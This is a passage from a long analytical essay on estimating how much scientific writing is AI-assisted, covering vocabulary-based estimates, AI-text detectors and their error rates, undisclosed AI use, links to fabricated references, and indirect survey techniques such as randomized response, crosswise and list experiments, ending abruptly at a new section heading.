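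Authors who declare AI use may also differ from those who use AI without declaring it. The estimate for 2025 would rise by 22 points if the first group used marker words twice as often as the second, and fall by 4 points if they used them half as often.

### Classifiers that judge each passage

Developers train classifiers on examples of human and AI-written text. The classifier scores each new passage, so it can indicate which papers, and which parts of them, appear to be AI-written. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran Pangram, a commercial detector, on papers from 13 biomedical journals. Pangram scored the text, excluding methods sections, in overlapping windows of several hundred words. In 2025, 12.4% of papers had at least one window that it classed as AI-written. It classed only 6 of 5,077 papers as fully AI-generated.

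False alarms can't explain much of this, because Pangram classed all of the 1,000 papers sampled from 2021 as human-written. To test for misses, Richard She removed a section from each of ten human-written papers and had several models write replacements. Pangram flagged every section by three of the models, but only 7 of 10 abstracts by GPT-5.1, which had just come out. The models wrote these sections from scratch, so the test doesn't show how well Pangram detects sections that an author edited afterwards.

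A much larger test found more misses. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite old abstracts from a general science journal. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed between 6.5% (GPT-5) and 79.8% (Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight Meta model) of each model's rewrites. On average it missed 33% of rewrites in the life sciences and 45% in the health sciences. If it also missed a third of the affected papers in Richard She's sample, the true share would be about 19% instead of 12.4%. This estimate is rough, because a detector has more chances to catch AI text in a full paper than in an abstract.

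Changes in the models that authors use can also distort a trend. If every author switched from GPT-5 to Muse-Glimmer, Pangram would flag almost four fifths fewer abstracts, even though the use of AI had not changed. Nakajima and Mizuno had the same problem with detectors they trained themselves. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with more than 99% for the version before Muse-Glimmer. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model version, caught nearly all AI rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. That false positive rate alone would produce an estimate about as high as Richard She's in a literature without any AI-written text.

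False alarms can also be more common on short texts. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, set their detector to raise false alarms on 1% of human texts, but it did so on 5.5% of those with 192 words or fewer. With a stricter threshold, a detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more AI-written text. *SnapJudge* (2026) presents a detector for mathematical text with a threshold so strict that it flagged only 0.008% of the proofs sampled from 2018, 2019 and 2021. By August 2026 it flagged 17.6% of the proofs sampled from arXiv papers.

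### Why the estimates range from 12% to 89%

| Study | Literature | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts, 2024 | Abstracts with any LLM processing (minimum) | 13.5% |
| Gray | Papers in all fields, 2024 | Surplus papers with two marker words | 12% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science abstracts, September 2024 | Substantially modified sentences | 22.5% |
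| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical full texts, December 2025 | Papers with any assistance | 89% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | The same papers | 255-word passages with any assistance | 40% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy full texts, 2025 | Papers with any assistance | 54% |
| Richard She | 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | Papers with a passage flagged as AI-written | 12.4% |
| *SnapJudge* | Proofs from arXiv papers, August 2026 | Flagged proofs | 17.6% |

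Gray's 12% and Richard She's 12.4% agree only by coincidence. Gray estimated how many more papers than expected contained at least two of certain words in 2024, which misses assisted papers that contain fewer than two or would have contained them anyway. Richard She's figure is for a year when LLM use was much higher, but it includes only papers with a passage that looks AI-written throughout. His figure is best compared with Holzwarth and colleagues' estimate of 77% for the whole of 2025.

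Most of the gap between 12.4% and 77% probably comes from how much LLM assistance a paper needs before each method counts it. Both studies count papers, but Holzwarth and colleagues count a paper if an LLM added a marker word anywhere in it. In the test by Liang and colleagues, proofreading raised their estimate by about one sentence in a hundred. The median paper in the PMC study had 5,156 words, or perhaps 200 sentences, so the same effect would amount to about two sentences per paper. That could be enough to add a marker word, but Pangram would be unlikely to flag a window of several hundred words because of one altered sentence.

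Even within a single method, the estimate also depends on whether papers or passages are counted. When Holzwarth and colleagues took a random 255-word passage from each paper, their estimate for December 2025 fell from 89% to 40%. The rate was highest for passages from discussion sections (68%) and lowest for those from methods sections (32%).

The two studies also cover different journals. Richard She's sample includes Nature, Science and Cell, where Pangram flagged very few papers, while PMC contains many journals that are less selective. The mix of authors' countries also differs, but this explains little of the gap, which persists within each country. Pangram flagged 7.4% of papers from the United States, 26% from China and 32% from South Korea. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for the same countries in 2025 were 39%, 82% and 85%.

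Both studies found more AI use in countries where English is not the main language, which fits the use of LLMs for translation and language editing. Some of the difference may come from editing, since Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may use LLMs just as often but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words.

Pangram's misses probably also account for some of the gap. Pangram found almost no AI-written text in papers from 2022 to 2024, but Liang and colleagues estimated that LLMs had substantially modified 8.9% of the sentences in Nature journals' abstracts by September 2024, or about 5.5% after subtracting the estimate for November 2022. Several of the journals in Richard She's analysis belong to the same publisher. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the modified sentences were thinly scattered or Pangram missed much of the text written with earlier models.

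But the 89% may be too high. Saad and Ting applied Holzwarth and colleagues' method to the full text of astronomy papers. For 2025, it gave 47% for marker words but 51% for the neutral words, where the right answer was zero. They attribute the error to longer papers, since the median length grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025. A longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once. A word that makes up one in every 5,000 has about a 59% chance of appearing in a 4,500-word paper and a 72% chance in a 6,400-word one. Extending the earlier trend corrects for this only if papers keep growing in a way that leaves the trend straight.

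Biomedical papers may not have lengthened in the same way, so we can't just subtract the error in astronomy from the 89%. Running the neutral-word test on the PMC papers would show how much of the estimate comes from length. Until then, the estimate for abstracts is safer, because abstracts are short and vary less in length. It was 68% in December 2025, and 67% when Holzwarth and colleagues limited every abstract to 255 words. Any paper with an AI-assisted abstract counts as AI-assisted, so the share of AI-assisted papers must be at least as high if the baseline is right.

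### How people would write without AI

That condition applies to every estimate based on vocabulary. Since late 2022, nobody has been able to observe how often scientists would use "crucial" or "these" if LLMs did not exist, and analyzing more papers does not reduce that uncertainty.

Saad and Ting's estimates depend heavily on the assumed baseline for marker words. Their main estimate for 2025, 54%, assumes that these words would have continued to spread at their pace from before 2020. Assuming instead that the words would have stayed at their 2020 level raises the estimate to 80%. Assuming that they would have drifted as much as neutral words did gives a figure in between. The main estimate's 95% interval, 46% to 62%, includes none of this uncertainty. Saad and Ting prefer the first assumption because the marker words were already spreading before 2020 and nothing suggests they would have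 stopped. Under that same assumption, a list of marker words drawn from astronomy papers also gave 80%, so the choice of words matters about as much as the choice of baseline.

Human writing has probably drifted in two opposite directions since 2022. In one direction, people who read a lot of AI-written text may copy its style. Holzwarth and colleagues say there is already some evidence of this in speech. Marker words would then become more common in papers written without LLMs, and the estimates would be too high. Other causes could also inflate the estimates. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) cautions that the features it tracks may also reflect disciplinary style or ordinary changes in language.

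Authors also remove words that have become known as signs of AI, which makes the estimates too low. Gray recounts that several studies publicised such words in March and April 2024. Authors then started avoiding the best-known ones, while lesser-known markers kept spreading. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) credits this discovery to Geng and Trotta, who argue that human editing makes simple word-based detection increasingly unstable.

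In astronomy, assisted papers used marker words at 3.5 times the expected rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026. A method that ignores this change can badly misestimate the share of assisted papers. Suppose the whole literature uses marker words at 1.25 times the expected rate. If assisted papers use them at 3.5 times that rate, 10% of papers are assisted (0.25 / 2.5). If assisted papers use them at only 1.5 times the expected rate, the share is 50% (0.25 / 0.5). Saad and Ting therefore re-estimated the ratio for assisted papers each quarter from the declared papers. As this ratio approaches 1, however, small errors in the expected rate cause larger errors in the estimated share.

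Holzwarth and colleagues believe that changes in human vocabulary are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing, but they acknowledge that it is unclear which of the two drifts is stronger. The problem will probably grow, since a trend that ended in 2022 is a weaker guide to 2026 than it was to 2023. Classifiers have the same problem. Richard She could measure Pangram's false alarms on papers from 2021, but not on papers that people wrote unaided in 2025 after years of reading AI-written text. *Beyond Via* (2026) adds that models' output may be becoming more human-like, which would also make human and AI text harder to tell apart.

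Researchers can check their method on text written before LLMs existed, when the correct estimate is zero. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) runs this test in response to Topaz and Bahl, who it says objected that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of prevalence. The test shows how much ordinary change in writing the method wrongly counts as AI use, but only for the kinds of change that happened in the years tested.

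Surveys offer a check that doesn't depend on vocabulary. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents reported using LLMs for help with writing. This is close to their estimate of 77% for 2025, although the survey counted people rather than papers and covered fields beyond biomedicine. Together with the estimates for abstracts and for astronomy, the survey makes it plausible that the share was above one half in both biomedicine and astronomy by late 2025, but the evidence is not precise enough to choose between, say, 70% and 90%.

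### Estimated use and disclosed use

Every study that compared signs of AI use with disclosures found far more signs of use. Saad and Ting found that 0.81% of astronomy papers from 2025 declared AI use, or about one for every 66 papers they estimate were assisted. He and Bu found that disclosure rose from 0.01% of papers in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They estimate that about 40 papers used AI for each one that disclosed it, which implies that around 17% of papers used it. In Gray's data, 1,551 of about 2.6 million articles from 2024 in Web of Science, another large database, disclosed using an LLM. That is 0.06%, or one disclosure for every 200 assisted papers if 12% were assisted.

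These ratios are as uncertain as the estimates behind them. If 80% of astronomy papers from 2025 were assisted, the ratio would be about 99 to 1 instead of 66 to 1. A reader of Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), a report on He and Bu's study, objected that some of the suspected authors may not have used AI. The objection is fair for individual papers, since none of the word-based methods can identify which papers were assisted, but false alarms can't explain the whole gap between estimated and disclosed use. Even Saad and Ting's lowest estimate for 2025 across all their variants, 36%, is more than forty times the disclosure rate. They also checked 150 random papers in which their search had detected no declaration, and none contained one.

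Not all undisclosed AI use breaks a rule. About 70% of the 5,114 journals that He and Bu examined had a policy on AI use, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure, but Gray notes that many publishers exempt copy-editing. Almost all the declarations in astronomy papers mention grammar, clarity or language editing, which is also the kind of use that Saad and Ting calibrated their method to detect. Much of the gap may therefore be uses that some journals don't require authors to report. He and Bu acknowledge that their method can't distinguish polishing text from generating it.

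Some authors probably conceal their AI use. In earlier work that Gray cites, about 80% of the authors who disclosed using an LLM reported using it for proofreading and editing, and only 3.5% for generating text. In a Springer Nature survey of researchers, 28% had used AI for editing and 8% for first drafts. Authors thus seem to disclose the less controversial uses more readily. None of the six papers that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated disclosed any AI use, although their journals required disclosure. Richard She then ran Pangram on 18 other 2025 papers by the same senior authors, and it classed only two as fully human-written.

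Journ
al policies don't seem to have slowed AI use. He and Bu found that estimated use grew at the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

### What writing assistance reveals about fabrication

LLM-assisted writing is now so common in biomedicine that its presence is weak evidence that a paper contains fabricated references. The Lancet audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 458 papers from 2025. If Holzwarth and colleagues are right that 77% of papers were assisted that year, and if every fabrication was in an assisted paper, about one assisted paper in 350 was affected. The audit missed many fabrications, so the true share is probably higher. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the share of PMC papers with a few unmatched references had risen by 1.4 percentage points by August 2025. If assisted papers account for that whole rise, about 2% of them were affected. On either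 estimate, at least 98% of assisted papers contain no fabricated reference of the kind these audits can find.

AI assistance is too common to be a strong sign of fabrication. Even if all fabrications were in the 77% of papers that were assisted, learning that a paper was assisted would raise the chance that it contains one by a factor of only 1.3 (1 / 0.77). A rarer sign could be more informative. If every fabrication were in the 12.4% of papers with a passage that Pangram flags, those papers would be eight times as likely as the average paper to contain one. Richard She's study did not establish such a link, because it tested the papers' prose and not their references or data. Checking the references of flagged and unflagged papers from the same journals would show whether there is one.

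Trends in assisted writing don't reliably show trends in fabrication. Between 2023 and 2025, the estimated share of assisted papers in PMC roughly quadrupled, from 19% to 77%, while the share with fabricated references in the Lancet audit rose about sixfold. If assisted papers contained fabrications at a constant rate, both shares would have grown by the same factor. Authors may have begun to ask models for references as well as better sentences, which would fit the explanation that new AI search tools caused the rise in fabricated references. The two trends will diverge further, because the share of assisted papers can't rise much above 89%, but fabrications can keep increasing long after nearly every author uses an LLM.

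Some fabrication also doesn't affect a paper's vocabulary. An author can ask a chatbot for a reference and paste it into a paragraph they wrote themselves, or have a program invent a dataset and then describe the results without help. Saad and Ting note that their method can't detect help with code or ideas. Multiplying the number of assisted papers by a laboratory rate of false references, such as 20% or 28%, would therefore give a wrong estimate, because it would include authors who never asked a model for a reference and miss those who used one only for references.

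Correlations, such as the one Zhao and colleagues found between LLM use and fabricated references, are more useful, though they don't show what caused an error. Gray cites a study in which papers with marker words were later retracted at almost twice the rate of other papers. But *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 papers in health informatics, concluded that assisted writing is not simply a sign of lower-quality work. These findings can both be true, because careless authors and paper mills use LLMs, and so do careful researchers who write in a second language. As more of these careful researchers use LLMs, marker words become less useful for finding careless authors and paper mills.

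## Asking people indirectly about hidden AI use

A paper's vocabulary can suggest that a model helped write it, but can't show whether the author opened the references the model proposed. The author knows, but may not want to admit it. Surveys on drug use, tax evasion and bribery have the same problem, so survey researchers use indirect questioning, a family of designs that hide each person's answer but still let researchers estimate how common a behaviour is.

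In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 112 of 180 LLM users (62%) said they had kept their use secret from someone. Hargis, in *Underreporting AI Use*, summarises a 2025 working paper that found that people often understate their AI use in surveys when they expect others to disapprove.

### Randomized response

The oldest technique, which Warner proposed in 1965, adds random noise to every answer. Suppose each respondent has a spinner that nobody else can see. It lands on "I have published a reference that I never looked up" three times out of four, and on "I have never published a reference that I didn't look up" the rest of the time. The respondent says only whether the statement is true, so an interviewer who hears "true" can't tell which statement the respondent means.

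If p is the chance of landing on the sensitive statement, then

share answering "true" = p × prevalence + (1 − p) × (1 − prevalence)

and solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (share answering "true" + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If 35% answer "true", the prevalence is (0.35 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 20%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with sensitivity and specificity both equal to p. A reference checker's specificity is hard to measure, but here the spinner sets the specificity at exactly 75%, provided respondents follow the instructions.

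*Research Misconduct*, a 2015 survey of medical graduates in Mashhad, Iran, describes another version, in which respondents are randomly assigned either the sensitive question or an unrelated, harmless one. Suppose two thirds get the sensitive question, and half of people would say yes to the harmless one. If 30% say yes overall, the harmless question accounts for 16.7 percentage points (a third of 50%). The other 13.3 points come from the two thirds who got the sensitive question, and dividing 13.3% by two thirds again implies a prevalence of 20%.

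Neither version guarantees honesty. Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* that some people refuse to give an incriminating answer even when the device requires it and it would be false.

### The crosswise model

The crosswise model replaces the spinner with a private fact whose frequency is known. Atsusaka and Stevenson (2021), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, illustrate it with a question about corruption in Costa Rica. Respondents read two statements: that they would bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket, and that their mother was born in October, November or December. They then choose between "both or neither is true" and "one of the two is true". Neither choice is an admission, so neither is obviously safer.

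The formula is Warner's, with "both or neither" in place of "true" and p as the share of people for whom the harmless statement is true, here about 25%. If 65% of respondents choose "both or neither", the estimate is (0.65 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1), or 20%. The two statements must be unrelated, and any error in p carries over into the estimate.

### List experiments

A list experiment divides respondents into two groups at random. One group reads a short list of harmless statements, and the other reads the same list with a sensitive statement added. Respondents report only how many statements are true for them, not which ones.

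prevalence = average count for the long list − average count for the short list

If the average is 1.70 for the long list and 1.50 for the short list, the estimated prevalence is 20%. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which applies the method to language models instead of people, states the method's two assumptions: the extra statement must not change how respondents answer the others, and respondents must report the true total. Anyone who counts every statement on the long list as true loses anonymity, so designers include at least one harmless statement that few people will agree with.

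### The price of anonymity

All three techniques add noise, so they need many more respondents than a direct question. For a list experiment with n respondents in two equal groups,

variance of the estimate = 4 × variance of the counts / n

If three unrelated statements are each true for half the respondents, the number true for each respondent has a variance of 0.75. A survey would then need 4 × 0.75 / 0.005², or 120,000, respondents for a standard error of half a percentage point. Even then, the 95% interval would extend one point either way, so the survey could barely distinguish a prevalence of 1% from zero.

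For a behaviour with a prevalence of 1%, a direct question needs about 400 respondents to reach the same standard error as a crosswise question (with p at 25%) with about 30,000. Protecting anonymity requires a proportionally smaller increase in sample size when the behaviour is more common. At a prevalence of 20%, the direct question needs 6,400 respondents to reach that standard error and the crosswise question about 36,000.

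Indirect questions are therefore impractical for something as rare as knowingly publishing a fabricated reference. They are better suited to common habits, such as citing papers without opening them. If 30% of authors did this, a list experiment with about 3,500 respondents could estimate the share with a standard error of three percentage points.

### Careless answers

A respondent who misunderstands a crosswise question or doesn't bother to read it may pick an answer at random. People who pick at random choose "both or neither" half the time, which the formula treats as a prevalence of 50%. Sayed and colleagues give the resulting bias, which leads to

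estimate = prevalence + careless share × (0.5 − prevalence)

Atsusaka and Stevenson report that earlier studies put the share of careless respondents between 12% and 30%. At those rates, a behaviour that nobody engages in would appear to have a prevalence of 6% to 15%. The error is most serious for rare behaviours. If 20% of respondents are careless, a true rate of 1% would be estimated as 10.8%, while a true rate of 40% would be estimated as 42%.

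This bias undermines the usual way of judging these techniques. Researchers rarely know the true rate of an embarrassing behaviour, so they tend to assume that the technique with the highest estimate got the most honest answers. Wolter and Diekmann, in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, question this assumption because the techniques can count innocent respondents as guilty. *Pouring water into wine* likewise cautions that high crosswise estimates could be explained by respondents ticking answers at random.

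A researcher who knows the careless share can remove the bias:

prevalence = (estimate − careless share / 2) / (1 − careless share)

If the estimate is 10.8% and 20% of respondents answer carelessly, the correction gives the correct rate of 1%. But assuming that 15% answer carelessly would give 3.9%, so the correction requires a good estimate of carelessness.

Atsusaka and Stevenson estimate the share of careless respondents by adding a second crosswise question about something almost nobody has done, such as paying a bribe to get to the top of a waiting list for an organ transplant. If the harmless statement is true of 25% of respondents, then 75% of attentive respondents should choose "both or neither", compared with 50% of careless ones. If 70% of all respondents choose it, then 80% were attentive. The method assumes that people are equally careless on both questions and that careless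 people pick each answer half the time, which researchers can encourage by randomizing the order of the answers. Atsusaka and Stevenson tested 49 published crosswise estimates and concluded that many would differ significantly from direct questioning only if fewer than 20% of respondents were careless.

Other corrections also have weaknesses. Some researchers drop respondents who fail a comprehension check, which biases the result if careless people are more or less likely to have done what the survey asks about. Others ask respondents whether they answered at random. Between 2% and 19% say they did, but careless respondents may answer this question carelessly too. In surveys of elite athletes about doping, Sayed and colleagues included a harmless statement that should have been true for everyone, "I am a licensed/accredited athlete", so that a wrong answer would reveal carelessness. But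 some athletes apparently didn't know they had a licence, because their sports association had arranged it.

List experiments can have the same bias. Careless respondents who pick a number at random average 1.5 on a three-item list and 2 on a four-item list, and the difference of 0.5 again looks like a prevalence of 50%.

### Surveys of research misconduct

Researchers began using indirect questions to study scientific misconduct long before ChatGPT. Direct surveys had found low rates of misconduct. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* describes one in which 33% of scientists admitted at least one questionable practice in the previous three years, but under 2% admitted outright misconduct.

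The Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity used randomized response for its two most sensitive questions. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 6,813 researchers. An estimated 4.3% had fabricated data or results in the previous three years (95% interval 2.9% to 5.7%), and 4.2% had falsified them. Most earlier surveys had found misconduct rates of 2% to 3%.

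The Dutch team thinks its figures may be more valid because of the technique, but careless answers could also have raised them. In Warner's design, random answers from about 9% of respondents would turn a true rate of zero into 4.3%. The estimate for researchers who had invented or altered data was 8.3%, almost the sum of the two separate rates, which would mean that hardly anyone had done both. That seems unlikely, since someone willing to invent data is probably also willing to alter them, and this suggests that the estimates are rough. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only 21% of researchers responded at the institutions where the team could calculate a response rate.

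In *Handle with Care*, Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2020) compared direct questions, a list experiment and the crosswise model in a survey of 15,972 academics in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They randomly assigned each respondent to one method. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in percentage points in brackets.

| Behaviour | Direct question | List experiment | Crosswise model |
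|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting the same results to several journals without saying so | 3.0% (0.3) | 2.2% (1.7) | −7.1% (2.5) |
| Manipulating data to confirm the research question | 1.5% (0.3) | −3.3% (2.0) | 9.0% (2.5) |

Two of the four indirect estimates are negative, which is impossible for a true rate. Chance could explain the −3.3%, which is less than two standard errors below zero, but it is an unlikely explanation for the −7.1%. Careless answers can't explain that figure either, because they push estimates up towards 50%. An error in p is more likely. Questions about birthdays had made academics suspicious in preliminary interviews, so the team used the statement "In the last 12 months I have attended more than four conferences" and estimated its frequency from a separate group. About a third of academics agreed with it. If the true share among the crosswise respondents was only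 two or three percentage points lower, a true rate of zero would produce an estimate of −7%.

The crosswise model's 9.0% estimate for data manipulation could reflect greater honesty, since about 95% of respondents said they would feel uncomfortable admitting to it. But the model would also give 9.0% if the true rate were the 1.5% found by direct questioning and 15% of respondents answered at random. Jerke and colleagues advise researchers to avoid both indirect techniques, or at least to use them with care. They add that education doesn't seem to solve the problem, since their respondents were all academics.

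Small surveys are even less precise. *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct* tested all three ways of asking on academics in the biological sciences in Britain, but only 187 took part and about 100 completed the list experiment. With that sample size and a count variance of 0.75, the standard error is about 17 percentage points.

### Students who cheat with AI

Two list experiments have measured AI use among students. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. One group counted how many of four harmless statements were true of them, such as having received a top mark in any subject. The other group's list added a fifth statement, about having cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. The average counts were 1.821 and 2.058, so an estimated 23.7%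 had cheated this way. Only 9.6% of the first group admitted it when asked directly.

The 14-point difference has a standard error of 7 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 28 points. Results for smaller groups are even less reliable. Nguyen and Goto estimate a rate of 33% for women in their later years of study and report that this is 43 points higher than for women in their first two years, which implies a rate of about −10% for the women in their first two years.

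The students hid past cheating but not plans to cheat. Asked directly, 22.5% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT in future, about the same as the list experiment's estimate of 21.6%. Fear of punishment could explain the difference, because the university can expel students who cheat repeatedly but has no obvious reason to punish an intention.

Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used a similar design in Britain in August 2024 and got similar results. The list estimate was 21.9%, with a standard error of 6.5 points, while 8.9% admitted cheating when asked directly. Careless answers probably didn't raise the list estimate. To protect respondents, Newton combined 0 and 7 into a single answer on the long list and counted it as 0, so random picks would average 3 on either list and add nothing to the difference between them.

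But the wording of the direct question may account for much of the gap. Students could also answer "I used them, but I don't know if it was cheating", and 9.4% did. Adding those who said yes brings the total to 18.3%, close to the list estimate. On the long list, these unsure students had to decide whether to count the statement as true. Students' descriptions of what they had done show that they defined cheating very differently. One who had ChatGPT write an essay plan called this "not cheating", while another considered it cheating to have asked it questions when stuck. Nguyen and Goto's direct question allowed only yes or no, so this explanation doesn't apply to the Vietnamese result, which is the better evidence that students conceal cheating.

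### Surveys of researchers' AI use

No study found so far has used randomized response, the crosswise model or a list experiment to ask researchers about their AI use or about references they didn't check. The closest is *Academics and Generative AI* (Yamamoto Ravenor, 2025), which calls its ten-question survey of 214 academics "indirect". There, the word means drawing conclusions from combinations of answers to ordinary questions about skills, teaching and policy. The survey can't show how common AI use is, because all the respondents already used generative AI and were reached through emails and academic networks.

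Other surveys ask directly and promise anonymity. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (190researchblog) summarises one with 6,215 responses from researchers at Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) collected no IP addresses and let respondents skip any question. The Danish Center for Studies in Research and Research Policy's *Survey on the use of generative AI in academic research* promises to anonymise its data but sends each researcher a personal link, which could make some less frank.

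Selwyn's *Academic (mis)uses of GenAI* reports on a survey about AI uses that academics think their colleagues would consider inappropriate. The survey received over 200 responses between December 2025 and March 2026. One academic wrote, "I question if I'm cheating somehow?" Such answers show that AI use is a sensitive subject for some researchers, but respondents chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample.

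### Comparing survey answers with chat histories

The best test of these questions comes from research participants rather than the people who publish research. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to complete online studies. They surveyed one group about AI use and examined the ChatGPT histories of another.

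In July 2026, the team surveyed 2,500 workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. It asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes (95% interval 8.7% to 14.3%). The other 1,996 took part in a double list experiment. Each person received two different lists of three harmless statements, and the team added the sensitive statement about AI use to one of them at random. Everyone therefore answered one list with that statement and one without it, which makes the estimate more precise. The resulting estimate was 14.2% (9.7% to 18.7%). An ordinary list experiment with a count variance of 0.75 would have needed about 5,700 people for the same precision. Even so, the double list was less precise than the direct question, which had a quarter as many respondents.

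The difference of 2.9 points is not statistically significant. If workers concealed AI use, the direct question probably underestimated it by no more than about eight points. Careless answers could also explain the whole difference, if about 8% of respondents picked their counts at random. Workers may have had less to hide than students, because the question did not mention cheating and some studies allow AI use.

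For the second part, the team contacted 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an unrelated study and used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these, 425 also shared their Prolific records, and 408 had usable data. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. The team found that workers had sent ChatGPT messages during 12,564 of these submissions. It then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any content that could answer part of the study.

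ChatGPT had assisted 68.4% of the workers at least once, but in only 7,100 submissions, or 1.0% (0.7% to 1.3%). Both figures can be true because the average worker had made about 1,750 submissions. Someone with a 0.1% chance of using ChatGPT in each submission has an 83% chance of using it at least once in 1,750 submissions. Only 13.5% of the workers had used it in 2% or more of their submissions. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of all assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate would have been 0.4%.

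The 1.0% is the more reliable of the two figures. On a sample of 100 submissions, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with a human annotator 88% of the time. The model classified only submissions with overlapping messages, so the rate would be 1.8% even if ChatGPT had helped with all of them. If it had classified every submission, a 12% error rate would have made an estimate of 1% unreliable. The share of workers who had ever used ChatGPT is more sensitive to errors, because one false positive is enough to count a worker as a user. That share can't exceed 79.7%, the percentage of workers with any overlapping message.

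Both figures could also be too low, since 76.5% of the donors regularly used other chatbots, whose histories the team didn't have. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably use it in studies more often than other workers do.

### Why the survey answers were so much lower

The survey and the chat histories cover different populations. In a follow-up with 500 of the survey respondents, 63.4% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68.4% of these weekly users had used AI in a study and none of the other workers had, the share among all workers would be 43%. That is three times the list estimate and far above its upper limit of 18.7%. The difference in ChatGPT use therefore explains only part of the gap. The donors may also have completed more studies than the average respondent, and so had more chances to use ChatGPT at least once.

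Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain much of the rest, because the list experiment, which should have removed it, raised the estimate by only 2.9 points. Forgetting is a better explanation. A worker who consulted ChatGPT twice in 1,750 studies may not remember it years later. Workers may also define help more narrowly than Sehgal and colleagues, who counted a submission if ChatGPT supplied any part of an answer. In 40% of assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. Anonymity doesn't fix forgetting or narrow definitions, so direct and indirect questions can produce similar estimates that are both far too low. Asking the 408 donors both questions would show how much of the gap comes from memory and definitions and how much from differences between the groups.

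A survey of authors would probably have the same problem, because many who had cited an unchecked reference only once or twice would have forgotten it. A question about each author's most recent paper would be easier to answer and would give a rate per paper, which researchers could compare with the results of audits.

### AI-written answers in online studies

Fabricated content can also enter papers without the researchers' knowledge when participants have a chatbot answer questions about their own attitudes or experiences. Those answers are invented data, though the researchers who publish them have done nothing wrong. In the chat histories, about 55% of the assisted submissions contained at least one such answer, which is roughly one in 180 of all submissions.

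Earlier estimates of AI use in online studies ranged from 0% to 35%. Zulkey (2024) reported on research in which a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. This is the share of people who reported any use, so the share of answers affected could be much lower. Some of the other high estimates came from tasks where using AI is tempting, such as summarising scientific text.

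If AI assistance were spread evenly over studies at a rate of 1%, a study with 500 participants would contain five assisted submissions on average and have a 99% chance of containing at least one. The effect on most results should be small. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI assistance in 10% of submissions shrank a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. If the bias is proportional to the rate of assistance, a 1% rate would shrink the effect to about 0.396. In another simulation, assistance in 4.4% of submissions raised an estimate by 2.3 percentage points, so a 1% rate would raise it by about half a point. An error of that size is minor when estimating an opinion held by half the population, but not when estimating a behaviour with a prevalence of 1%.

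Current safeguards catch few of these submissions. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, about the same share as for unassisted ones. Among the assisted submissions they had approved or rejected, 60 came with chats showing that the study prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all 60. Prolific offers an AI detector, but it covers only open-ended questions, and about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats. Because so few workers account for most of the assistance, Sehgal and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious patterns across each worker's submissions. They found no rise in the rate of AI assistance over more than three years, but their data end in February 2026 and cover one of the highest-quality platforms.

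### Errors that authors never notice

Indirect questions can uncover only what respondents know about themselves. In the Dutch survey, only 0.6% of researchers said, when asked without randomized response, that they frequently referenced sources improperly. Yet Baethge and Jergas found that about 17% of cited claims in medical papers were wrong in some way. The first figure counts researchers who frequently err and the second counts claims, so they are not directly comparable, but many authors who misquote a source are presumably unaware of it.

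Authors who don't know they have published a fabricated reference will honestly say they haven't, even if a spinner or list keeps their answers private. Authors can say whether they took references from a chatbot and whether they opened them, but someone has to look up the references to find out how many don't exist.

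## How published fabrications persist and reach training corpora

Moderators, reviewers, editors and readers can all look up an author's references, but few do, and most fabricated references that authors submit reach print and stay there. Corpus builders then collect the papers and convert them into training text. This conversion removes only some kinds of fabrication.

### From manuscript to published record

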